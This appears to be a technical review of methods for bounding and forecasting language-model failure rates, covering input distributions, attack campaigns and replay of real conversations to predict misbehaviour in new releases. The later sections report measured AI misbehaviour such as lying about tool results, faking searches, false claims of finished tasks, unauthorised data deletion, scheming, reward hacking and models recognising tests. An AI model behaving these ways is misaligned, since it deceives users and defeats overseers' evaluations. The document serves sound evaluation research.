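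The whole field needs better checks. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "still in its infancy". *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers how to score estimates of probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. An ordinary average error barely registers the difference between those two values. But underestimates can hide a real danger and overestimates can waste auditing effort, so the paper proposes a family of scoring rules that accounts for both.

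### Proven lower bounds

The tree search by Nazeri and colleagues gives a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. The bound cannot be wrong by chance, because it is the sum of the exact probabilities of the harmful responses the search finds. The search uses patterns in the model's internal activity to choose which partial responses to continue. If those patterns are misleading, the search finds fewer harmful responses and the bound is lower but still valid.

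In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and allowed each method 1,000 tokens. At temperature 1.0, sampling produced no failures and gave an upper bound of 5.2% on the probability of failure, while the search proved a lower bound of 4 in 10 million. At temperature 0.2, the proven lower bound fell to less than one in a quintillion, and the upper bound from sampling was 3.8%. Shorter responses could explain the small difference in the upper bounds, because a few more samples would fit into the 1,000 tokens.

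Such a result can refute a safety claim. If a specification required a failure probability below one in 10 million on this prompt, the search would have shown, without needing a confidence level, that the model violates it at temperature 1.0. If a million people sent the prompt, the chance of at least one failure would be at least 33%. However, this certainty covers only what the grader counts as a failure. The grader here was a list of words, so the search proved that the model can produce certain words, which is weaker than proving that it can give useful instructions.

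A lower bound on the probability of harm cannot show that a model is safe. Showing safety requires an upper bound on the failure rate, and a lower bound of 4 in 10 million is compatible with a true rate of 4 in 10 million, 1% or 50%. To get an upper bound from the search, an evaluator would have to add the probability of every response the search did not examine, as BEAVER does for short responses. After 1,000 tokens of searching, those unexamined responses could account for almost all of the probability.

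More searching can raise a lower bound but never reduce it, so a search that finds little does not show that a model is safe. For Phi-4 at temperature 0.2, the proven lower bound on a similar prompt was zero. This could mean that the model never gives the harmful answer, or that the search spent its 1,000 tokens on the wrong branches. The only upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer to that prompt was 26%, which came from sampling.

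## Arguments for choosing one input distribution over another

In C3LLM's cybercrime tests, Claude Sonnet 4 looked much less safe when the program assembled the same questions by a different rule. An evaluator who publishes the result under one rule needs a reason from outside the test for preferring that rule.

### One classifier, three accuracies

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a program that correctly classifies 95% of cat photographs and 85% of dog photographs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a random sample of German pet photographs would give 90.7%. A customer who wants 90% accuracy would accept the program based on the first test and reject it based on the second, although both testers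 counted correctly.

Either tester could have repaired the result by weighting each class by its true share:

(4/7) × 95% + (3/7) × 85% = 90.7%.

Reweighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise. With the first tester's photographs, the 100 photographs of dogs get three sevenths of the weight, and the 95% margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points. A thousand photographs in the right proportions would give a margin of 1.8 points.

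The weights correct only the mix of classes. If the testers used studio portraits and the customer uses a night-time camera, the 90.7% figure is still wrong. Wiesbrock proposes dividing the classes further until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, but he admits that nobody can do this systematically with realistic resources.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in language models. GPT-4o scored about 91% on one set of reading questions and 55% on a harder set. If a tenth of users' questions resembled the harder set, its overall accuracy would be 87%, and if nine tenths did, it would be 59%. The choice of distribution matters most for a model with uneven performance like this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 90% and 84% on the two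 sets, so the same change of mix would only lower its overall accuracy from 89% to 85%.

### Operational profiles and design domains

Decades ago, software engineers also had to choose an input distribution for testing. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes the operational profile, a quantitative account of how people will use a system. In its simplest form, it lists the system's operations and the probability of each. For a telephone service, Musa (1999) assigned a probability of 0.18 to an answered voice call without a pager, 0.17 to an unanswered one and 0.15 to a fax. Testers can draw operations with those probabilities.

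Frequencies matter because the number of faults in a program is a poor guide to how often it fails. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

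Zhao separates testing to find faults from testing to estimate reliability. A search for faults should favour hard and suspicious cases, while an estimate of reliability has to use inputs that reflect actual use or correct for the difference. Most red-teaming is a search for faults, so its success rate does not estimate how often ordinary users will see a failure.

Automated driving has a related idea, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a vehicle should work, such as particular roads, weather and times of day. In the terms used here, a design domain is an input region and an operational profile is an input distribution. A design domain can include both snow and sunshine without specifying how often each occurs.

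Wiesbrock turns a design domain for driverless trains into a distribution. The engineer lists the objects and conditions a train may meet, estimates how often each occurs, and describes how they depend on one another. An algorithm then combines these into probabilities for whole scenes. The dependencies can matter as much as the separate frequencies. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's prompts are in Welsh and 10% ask about medicines. Anywhere from 0% to 10% of prompts could be Welsh questions about medicines, and a model that fails only on those questions could have a failure rate anywhere in the same range.

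### What each source of prompts can support

The smallest useful region contains different wordings of one request. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of Llama 2 13B varied by up to 76 percentage points across prompt formats with the same meaning. Testing one wording is therefore not enough, but the experiment gives no failure rate for users because it did not measure how often people use each format. Zhao suggests estimating those frequencies from users' edits and from the ways people naturally phrase a request. A failure rate based on these estimates would still apply only to that request.

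Other researchers define regions in embedding space, where a program represents each sentence as a list of numbers. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, study classifiers that detect when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A verifier can prove, without sampling, that the classifier gives the right label to every point in a box around a known question. Usually only a tiny fraction of those points correspond to valid sentences, so a failure rate measured by drawing points uniformly from the box would mostly describe inputs that nobody can type.

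Small regions were easier to verify but contained fewer unseen sentences. Casadio and colleagues did better on both counts with boxes drawn around several paraphrases of a question. Such a box can still contain a sentence with a different meaning. For example, one language model rephrased a question about whether the user was talking to a human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer about the chatbot's identity. If that sentence falls inside the box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it.

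Templates and question graphs cover more requests, and anyone can reproduce the test and inspect the region. But the programmer chose the probabilities, often for convenience, so they are not evidence of how people use the model. Such a distribution is well suited to comparing models on the same task or refuting a claim that a model reliably handles a stated family of requests.

Experts can also choose the mix of prompts. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has an official set of 12,000 prompts, with 1,000 for each of 12 hazards such as violent crime and defamation. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILUMINATE* that the prompts represent both naive users, who ask directly, and users who know a few simple tricks. Equal numbers give every hazard a reasonable sample, but real users surely don't ask about all 12 equally often, so multiplying the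 overall failure rate by the number of conversations would not predict the number of failures. An evaluator who knew how often each hazard and type of user came up could reweight the separate results.

Weights can also reflect severity. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, point out that weighting scenarios by frequency estimates average performance in deployment, while giving extra weight to dangerous scenarios measures something else. Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks could delete a database, and the agent fails in 20% of those tasks and 0.1% of the rest. Its average failure rate in use is about 0.3%, but weighting the two kinds of task equally gives about 10%. The 0.3% figure can be used to forecast the number of failures, though the 10% figure gives more warning about the danger to the database.

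An average failure rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group of people. Wiesbrock considers a train that may fail to detect at most one in 100 million people on the track. If it misses one in 10 billion light-skinned people and one in 50 million dark-skinned people, and the groups are equally large, the average is about one in 100 million. The requirement should apply to each group separately, so the train should be tested on the deployment distribution restricted to each group.

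Recorded traffic usually comes closest to the deployment distribution. It also lets evaluators sample likely failures more heavily and correct their estimates for it. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025) used 50,000 film reviews as a stand-in for recorded inputs to DistilBERT, a small model that labelled them positive or negative. A random sample of 200 reviews contained about 22 errors on average. A method that favoured reviews likely to cause errors found about 76 and estimated overall accuracy about as well as random sampling did. Another method found 79 errors but estimated accuracy less well.

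However, a new product has no usage records, and privacy rules may remove some of an older product's records. Recorded users were also replying to an earlier model and might have replied differently to a new one. This problem remains when a developer replays their conversations with a new model, as OpenAI has done. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem in California's records of driverless car tests, which count how often the automated system disengages. Companies choose their own routes and conditions, so a low rate may reflect easy roads.

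Collections of attacks describe what particular attackers tried at a particular time. Kaur treats deployment as a mixture of ordinary use, requests that resemble misuse, and deliberate attacks, and recommends measuring how far a test is from each. A test can be unlike ordinary traffic and still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check whether it does.

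### A clean test says nothing about an unrelated distribution

Suppose a procedure grades a model's responses to 299 prompts drawn from a test distribution Q and returns a 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate under the deployment distribution P. If nothing is assumed about how P relates to Q, the bound can hardly ever be below 100%, even for a perfect model.

The proof compares two models. One never fails. The other fails on every prompt in a set A and on no others, where A has a probability of one in a million under the test distribution Q. With a probability of at least 99.97%, all 299 test prompts fall outside A, and the two models' results are identical. Since nothing links the deployment distribution P to Q, every prompt in deployment could come from A, in which case the flawed model always fails. Any bound below 100% on its failure rate would then be false, so the procedure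 can return such a bound in at most 5% of its tests of that model. The two models' results differ in at most 0.03% of tests, so the procedure can return such a bound in at most 5.03% of tests of the perfect model.

Adding more prompts doesn't help, because the same argument works with a smaller A. The argument is a fuller version of Kaur's extreme case. To say anything about P, an evaluator has to assume something that rules out such a pair of distributions.

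### Assumptions that link the two distributions

One useful assumption is that P(A) ≤ ρQ(A) for every set A. In words, no kind of input is more than ρ times as common in deployment as in the test. Taking A to be F, the set of inputs on which the model fails, gives

P(F) ≤ ρQ(F).

If outputs are random, the same bound holds for the average of q(x), since Σ P(x)q(x) ≤ ρ Σ Q(x)q(x). If 520 prompts drawn from Q produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57% under Q and, with ρ = 10, 5.7% under P. Certifying a 1% bound under P would require a 0.1% bound under Q, which takes 2,995 prompts with no failures.

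An evaluator can sometimes make this assumption true by design. If each test prompt has a one-in-five chance of being a random draw from live traffic, then Q(A) is at least P(A)/5 for every A, so ρ is at most 5 no matter where the other prompts come from.

When ρ is computed over exact wordings, it can be very large. If Q is uniform over a billion prompts and one particular prompt makes up a thousandth of users' messages, that prompt is a million times more common in deployment than under Q, so ρ is at least a million. Evaluators can instead compare the frequencies of broad kinds of request, but then they have to assume that each kind has the same failure rate in the test as in deployment. That assumption may be harder to defend than the value of ρ.

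Another link uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between P(A) and Q(A) for any set A. If this distance is τ, then

P(F) ≤ Q(F) + τ.

In the earlier example, all 299 prompts in the clean test were in English, but a tenth of users write in another language. If the English prompts follow the same distribution in the test and in use, τ is 10% and the bound rises from 1% to 11%. The ratio bound provides no useful limit here, because ρ is infinite when the test never includes the other language.

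For rare failures, the ratio bound is usually more useful, since ten times a small rate may still be small. The other bound adds τ, and even a τ of 1% is 100 times a failure rate of one in 10,000. It is also hard to show that τ is small. Comparing a sample of prompts from P with one from Q can reveal that the distributions differ, but when possible prompts vastly outnumber the sampled ones, the comparison cannot rule out a difference of 1% without further assumptions.

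The two links can also be combined. If all but a share τ of deployment satisfies the ratio condition, the failure rate under P is at most ρQ(F) + τ. This bound is useful in the common case where the test covers most kinds of use in roughly the right proportions but misses a few entirely.

### Reweighting old results

If the evaluator knows how P and Q differ, it is better to correct the results than to assume the worst. The density ratio w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) is the number of times more common an input is in deployment than in the test. In the first pet test, it is 0.63 for a cat and 4.29 for a dog. The program got 45 cats and 15 dogs wrong, and

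(45 × 0.63 + 15 × 4.29)/1,000 ≈ 9.3%,

which agrees with the accuracy of 90.7%. Wiesbrock proposes this method for relating old test results to a new profile. It requires test data for every class that matters in deployment, and the evaluator has to recalculate the confidence level.

When no test case fails, the weighted failure rate is zero whatever the weights, so the evaluator needs an upper bound instead. One simple way to get one is to keep each test case with probability w(x)/ρ, where ρ is now the largest weight, and discard the others. If the 1,000 photographs were independent draws from Q, this would keep all of the dogs (about 100) and about 133 of the cats. These 233 or so photographs would be independent draws from P, so the Clopper-Pearson bound would apply. With no failures, the bound on the failure rate under P would be 1.3%, compared with 0.3% under Q from the original thousand.

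Nobody publishes P(x)/Q(x) for prompts the way national statistics give the ratio of dogs to cats. An evaluator can estimate the ratio for prompts by training a classifier to distinguish test prompts from user prompts, but any error in the estimate carries over into the bound. Reweighting can also make the bound much larger, by a factor of about twenty in Zollo and colleagues' toxicity test.

### When nobody knows the shares

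Zhao suggests using a set of plausible profiles when the evidence does not support a single one, and reporting the worst result over the set. For example, if dogs make up between 30% and 60% of a customer's photographs, the pet classifier's accuracy is between 89% and 92%, so the evaluator can promise at least 89%.

If the evaluator doesn't know what share of inputs comes from each class, the worst possible mix consists entirely of the worst class, so every class needs its own bound. With 20 classes and 95% confidence overall, certifying a failure rate of at most 1% takes 597 prompts without a failure in each class, or 11,940 in total, compared with 299 for a single known mix. The certificate then holds for any mix of the 20 classes, but it does not cover a new class or a change in the kinds of prompt within a class.

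### Does open-ended conversation have a distribution?

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, object that writing down a distribution over all possible inputs "does not establish an empirically warranted deployment model". What a user types next may depend on the user's choices, the model's last reply and the design of the product. Past conversations alone cannot determine how people will respond in future. Mukundan and colleagues argue that a benchmark average is not a guarantee unless the evaluator can justify the assumptions that connect the test to later use.

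Some of the medical research they review supports this. In one experiment with 1,298 participants, people who consulted a language model identified the relevant medical conditions less accurately than people who used their usual resources, even though the models did well when tested alone. Some users left out important information. A test whose prompts always include the relevant facts therefore has a different input distribution from the prompts patients write. In another study, doctors judged 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Mukundan and colleagues note that these percentages do not estimate how often patients receive unsafe advice in routine use.

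The objection is convincing against a guarantee about all future conversations with a general chatbot, but it does not affect a claim about a stated distribution, which is true or false regardless of what users do later. Mukundan and colleagues also accept that a bounded workflow may have a defensible distribution. An assistant that only handles billing disputes is one example. Customers will sometimes ask it about something else, but if records show that this happens in at most 0.5% of conversations, the evaluator can add 0.5 percentage points to the bound.

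When it is hard to justify using any single distribution, an evaluator can test several and report each result. A buyer who expects mostly medical questions can then look at the result for medical prompts. If one model does better than another under every plausible distribution, the buyer can choose it without knowing which distribution is right. Agreement across distributions is weaker evidence when the same team wrote all the prompts, since every set of prompts may omit the same kind of request.

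Mukundan and colleagues also call for monitoring after release, which relies on observation instead of a forecast and can detect changes in what users ask. Monitoring works well for failures that are common and easy to correct, but poorly for a failure that would be catastrophic the first time it happened.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker reads each response before choosing the next prompt, so his prompts are not independent draws from one distribution. Suppose his first 99 prompts fail, his hundredth is a jailbreak that always works, and he repeats it 900 times. He has succeeded on 901 of 1,000 prompts, but a binomial interval around 90% would not be useful, because his chance of success was low before he found the jailbreak and 100% afterward.

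After release, the deployment distribution also depends on the model's weaknesses, because attackers switch to whatever works. A small ρ is indefensible in this case, since a prompt that rarely appeared in the test could become the most popular attack within a day.

An evaluator can still get independent trials by treating a whole campaign as one case, as Kaur recommends. Each campaign has to start from scratch, with a different operator or random seed and no shared notes. The model must stay the same throughout, and every campaign needs the same limit on time or number of prompts. If 59 such campaigns all fail, the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that at most 5% of campaigns of this kind would succeed. If each campaign used 100 prompts, counting all 5,900 prompts as independent trials would give a bound of 0.05%, which is a hundred times too low for campaigns.

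The campaigns also have to come from a stated population of attackers. If six people ran all 59 campaigns and each person's skill mostly determined the outcome, the test would provide only about six independent observations, and the 95% bound would be 39%. A certificate based on students with two hours each is weak evidence about a criminal group with six months. The certificate also covers only attackers who start from scratch, because once one attacker publishes a jailbreak, others can copy it and their chances of success rise together.

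Sometimes nobody can specify a population of attackers. The evaluator can then report who tried to attack the system, for how long and with what tools, but has no basis for stating a probability. Zhao keeps claims about reliability separate from arguments about security for a similar reason.

### Writing the defence

Lin and colleagues recommend starting from the claim and working back to the data it needs. Zhao's example is a customer-support assistant that answers billing questions but cannot change accounts. The company will accept it only if the 95% upper bound on severe failures, such as wrong billing advice or disclosure of private data, is below 2.5% of conversations. If the evaluator runs 299 independent conversations and finds no severe failures, the bound is 1.0% for the test distribution. A written defence has to explain why that bound supports the claim about customers.

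A defence of an input distribution should begin with the sampling frame, the list or process from which the conversations came. In an evaluation on billing disputes, this could be every dispute opened between June and August, with an equal chance of selection for each. If a program plays the customer after the opening message, the defence should also include the program's instructions and settings.

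The evaluator next lists the excluded groups and each one's share of traffic. If 4% of customers refused to let the company use their data, the test provides no evidence about them without a further assumption. In the worst case, they add 4 points to the bound, raising it from 1.0% to about 5%, well above the limit of 2.5%. The evaluator would need separate evidence about those customers, perhaps from volunteers, or have to leave them out of the claim.

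Evaluators should give the source of any weights they use and report the unweighted results for each class so that readers can apply their own. They should also give dates for the traffic, the weights and the version of the assistant, and show that they fixed the distribution before seeing any results. Kaur recommends registering the sampling plan in advance, because someone who tries four distributions and publishes the most flattering one has a much weaker result than the certificate suggests.

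An evaluation must either make a separate claim about attackers, with attack campaigns as the unit, or explicitly exclude them. Ghosh and colleagues exclude them from AILuminate, stating that neither type of user in the benchmark represents an expert attacker who adapts to the model's responses.

A sensitivity analysis then shows how wrong the distribution could be before the claim fails. Suppose 0.5% of disputes are of a kind the test missed, and no other kind is more than twice as common in use as in the test. The bound is then 2 × 1.0% + 0.5%, or just under 2.5%. The company can then check these assumptions. A new tariff, for instance, could easily triple the number of disputes about one charge.

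After release, the evaluator should grade a random sample of live conversations. This sample comes from the deployment distribution itself, so 299 independent conversations without a severe failure would support a 1% upper bound on the rate of severe failures for that period, with no assumption about ρ or τ. Zhao recommends light monitoring between full tests, and a new assessment when the model, its instructions, its filters or its users change materially. The company has to plan its logging before release, because Lin and colleagues warn that missing information about use may be impossible to recover later. They also recommend outside audits or controlled access to the data, because the company holds the best evidence and has an interest in the result.

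## Checks of test distributions against real user traffic

An evaluator who has the logs of a live product can measure how much a test differs from real use. Outside researchers rarely have such logs, so they use public collections of conversations. Kaur checked two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, against one of these collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million conversations between users and chatbots.

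### Benchmark prompts and ordinary queries

Kaur took 9,089 user queries from the collection and measured the similarity between pairs of prompts in two ways. One used TF-IDF, which scores the words two prompts share and gives rare words more weight, and the other compared sentence embeddings. Pairs of benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 with TF-IDF and 0.19 with embeddings. Pairs made up of a benchmark prompt and a user query averaged 0.057 and 0.055, about a third as much.

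Some of this gap would appear even if users often sent such prompts, because the benchmarks cover a narrow subject and users ask about everything. Two ordinary queries picked at random might be just as dissimilar, but Kaur gives no figure for that. To bound the failure rate in deployment, an evaluator also needs to know how many times more common a given kind of prompt is there than in the test, which can't be worked out from an average similarity. On two other measures, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the user queries (0.014 to 0.020). Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks together represent deployment no better than one does.

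Kaur's figures are a reason not to read an AdvBench result as a failure rate for ordinary users. Because the comparison covers only ordinary use, the figures are not evidence of how well AdvBench represents attackers.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tried to avoid the mismatch by taking test inputs from its own traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which has four steps:

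1. Pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message. This part is the prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour, then use a fixed grader for each known kind to estimate how often it occurs.
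4. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The last step is unusual because it lets anyone who sees the results check whether the test predicted what happened. The method tests one reply at a time, so it leaves out how users would have responded to the new model's answers. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

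The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All the models were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, of which eleven were disallowed content, such as hate speech, and nine were signs of misalignment, such as misstating what a tool returned. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, and they simulated the two earlier releases in retrospect.

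All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and chats by OpenAI employees. They also left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and the API, which other companies use to build products on the models. They don't report what share of traffic these groups make up, so a reader cannot add that share to a bound as the evaluator of the billing assistant did. The excluded conversations may well have a different failure rate, for example because someone with a harmful request might prefer a temporary chat.

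### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The researchers compared it with replay on nine categories of disallowed content over three releases, for a total of 27 cases. In 13 of these, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Over all 27 cases, replay was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

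The two methods disagreed on five of the 13 large changes, and replay was right every time. Three of the five concerned extremism, where the challenging prompts produced no failures from any model and so predicted no change. This is a weakness of a fixed list, but it means that the difference between 12 and 7 correct predictions depends heavily on one category.

Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. The table gives six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

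| Category | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stated awareness of a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast of its rate was 21 times too low. Replay did very well at forecasting the rate of lying about tools, which tripled. A forecast of no change would have missed that increase.

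Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, over all three releases. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for forecasts from replay and 0.87 for forecasts that reuse GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 either way.

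The study's main registered hypothesis was that replay would beat this no-change forecast, and the results did not support it. The test scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. Replay did better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, choosing those categories favours replay, because the no-change forecast is off by at least that factor in all of them. Nobody knows before release which categories they will be.

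Replay also gave better estimates than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. Those estimates were probably poor anyway, because the researchers converted test scores into rates using a line fitted to only three earlier models in each category. They registered their first forecasts in March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and these did not significantly beat either alternative. The forecasts in the table come from an improved version of the method, which they registered in April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes.

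### Where the errors came from

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by more than chance can explain. It was 1.7 per 100,000, or about three cases in 200,000 conversations, and the 95% upper bound for three cases is 3.9 per 100,000. The actual rate was nine times higher than that bound. A binomial certificate based on the replay would have been badly wrong, even though the prompts came from real users of the same product.

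After the release, the researchers could replay GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This let them separate two sources of error. Let A be the actual rate, R₁ the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own prefixes, and R₀ the rate when it replays GPT-5.2's. Then

A/R₀ = (A/R₁) × (R₁/R₀).

A/R₁ compares rates for the same model and the same source of prefixes, so any difference beyond chance must come from the replay environment. In R₁/R₀, only the prefixes differ. The two errors can partly cancel. If A is 40, R₁ is 10 and R₀ is 20, the replay environment makes the rate four times too low, but the old prefixes double it, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only two.

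The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. An evaluator who checks only the choice of prompts could therefore miss the larger source of error.

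The small effect of the prefixes is encouraging, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar models in the same product, a few months apart. A new tool or a much more capable model could change what people ask far more. Traffic also changes between releases. In the median category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though changes to the models' instructions during that time may explain some of this. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations.

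Later results show that the method is hard to keep checking. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (2026), the safety report released with the model, the median error from the environment alone was a factor of 1.5, and several of these errors were too large to be noise. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the replay method too much since making them.

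### Looking for new kinds of misbehaviour

Graders for known categories cannot find a new category, so a separate program searches the replies for anything unexpected. This search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 real conversations after release and found no new kinds of misbehaviour. If a new kind occurred in at least 0.00286% of replies, or about one in 35,000, the sample would have at least a 99.5% chance of containing ten or more examples. If there were up to ten new kinds this common, they can be 95% confident that the sample contained at least ten examples of each.

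The bound assumes that the search always finds any kind of misbehaviour that has ten examples in 700,000 conversations. The evidence for that assumption is one success with a fairly common behaviour. The researchers could test it by planting ten examples of several invented misbehaviours and counting how many the search finds.

### Old public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators cannot replay OpenAI's private logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether they can instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Volunteers shared these chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of the conversations and compared the results with production rates.

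The forecasts were imprecise but informative. Their correlation with the actual rates, which ranged over four orders of magnitude, was 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11. With WildChat, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared at a rate similar to the real one, although the original conversations came from models that did not do this. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data. In 64% of cases, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing.

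It did much worse on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times larger in these categories than in the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, including these six. The 37-fold figure uses raw rates, so a few categories with almost no cases in WildChat may account for much of it. Worse results on the agent categories are unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and few involved tools.

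Outside evaluators also rarely see a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect deception. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 3.6 to 4.0, and the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Researchers can use the same conversations to compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates high-stakes scenarios. The flagged rates and Petri scores ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This could mean that a model's behavior in ordinary chats indicates how it behaves when the stakes are high, or that common faults such as made-up facts drive both rankings. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation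 is right. They had checked the flagged rates for OpenAI's models against real use, but could not do the same for the other companies' models without those companies' logs.

### Simulating a coding agent's tools

Replaying a coding agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Giving an untested model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore have a second language model invent the tool results.

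The researchers tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator works better with more information, so they gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and results, and read-only access to network services. If a command needs only the code, the simulator can run it on the copy and return the real output.

Another model judged realism by trying to pick the real continuation of a session over a simulated one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra information and 49.5% when the simulator had all of it. A rate of 50% means that this judge could not tell them apart, but a better judge might. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card reports a rate of 42% with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge.

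Comparing misbehaviour rates is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex sessions, its rates in most categories were similar to the real ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the replay predicted that serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, would be more frequent than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when employees used the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 Codex tasks. The grader flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replays (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). Both models worked from the same prefixes, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about use within the company, because outside customers give their agents different work.

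### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with a real user. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It threatens any claim that carries a test result over to deployment, because the failure probability q(x) then depends on more than the prompt x. Small details of the environment can reveal that nobody will use the answer, so failure rates in testing and deployment could differ even if the two prompt distributions were identical.

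Williams and colleagues used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a finished conversation came from a test. They searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. They also searched more broadly for reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor it. The table gives the share of conversations with each sign of awareness.

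| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Stated awareness of an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

Scheming here means secretly working against the developer, and reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task. The separate copy often recognised tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Real prompts mostly lack these cues. When the copy mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

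The similar rates for replay and real use are good evidence that replay removes the obvious cues. They don't prove that the two are indistinguishable, because the copy never had to pick which of two conversations was the replay and which was real. GPT-5.2 was also replaying its own conversations, whereas in a forecast for a new model, an older model wrote the earlier replies, and the new one might notice the change in style.

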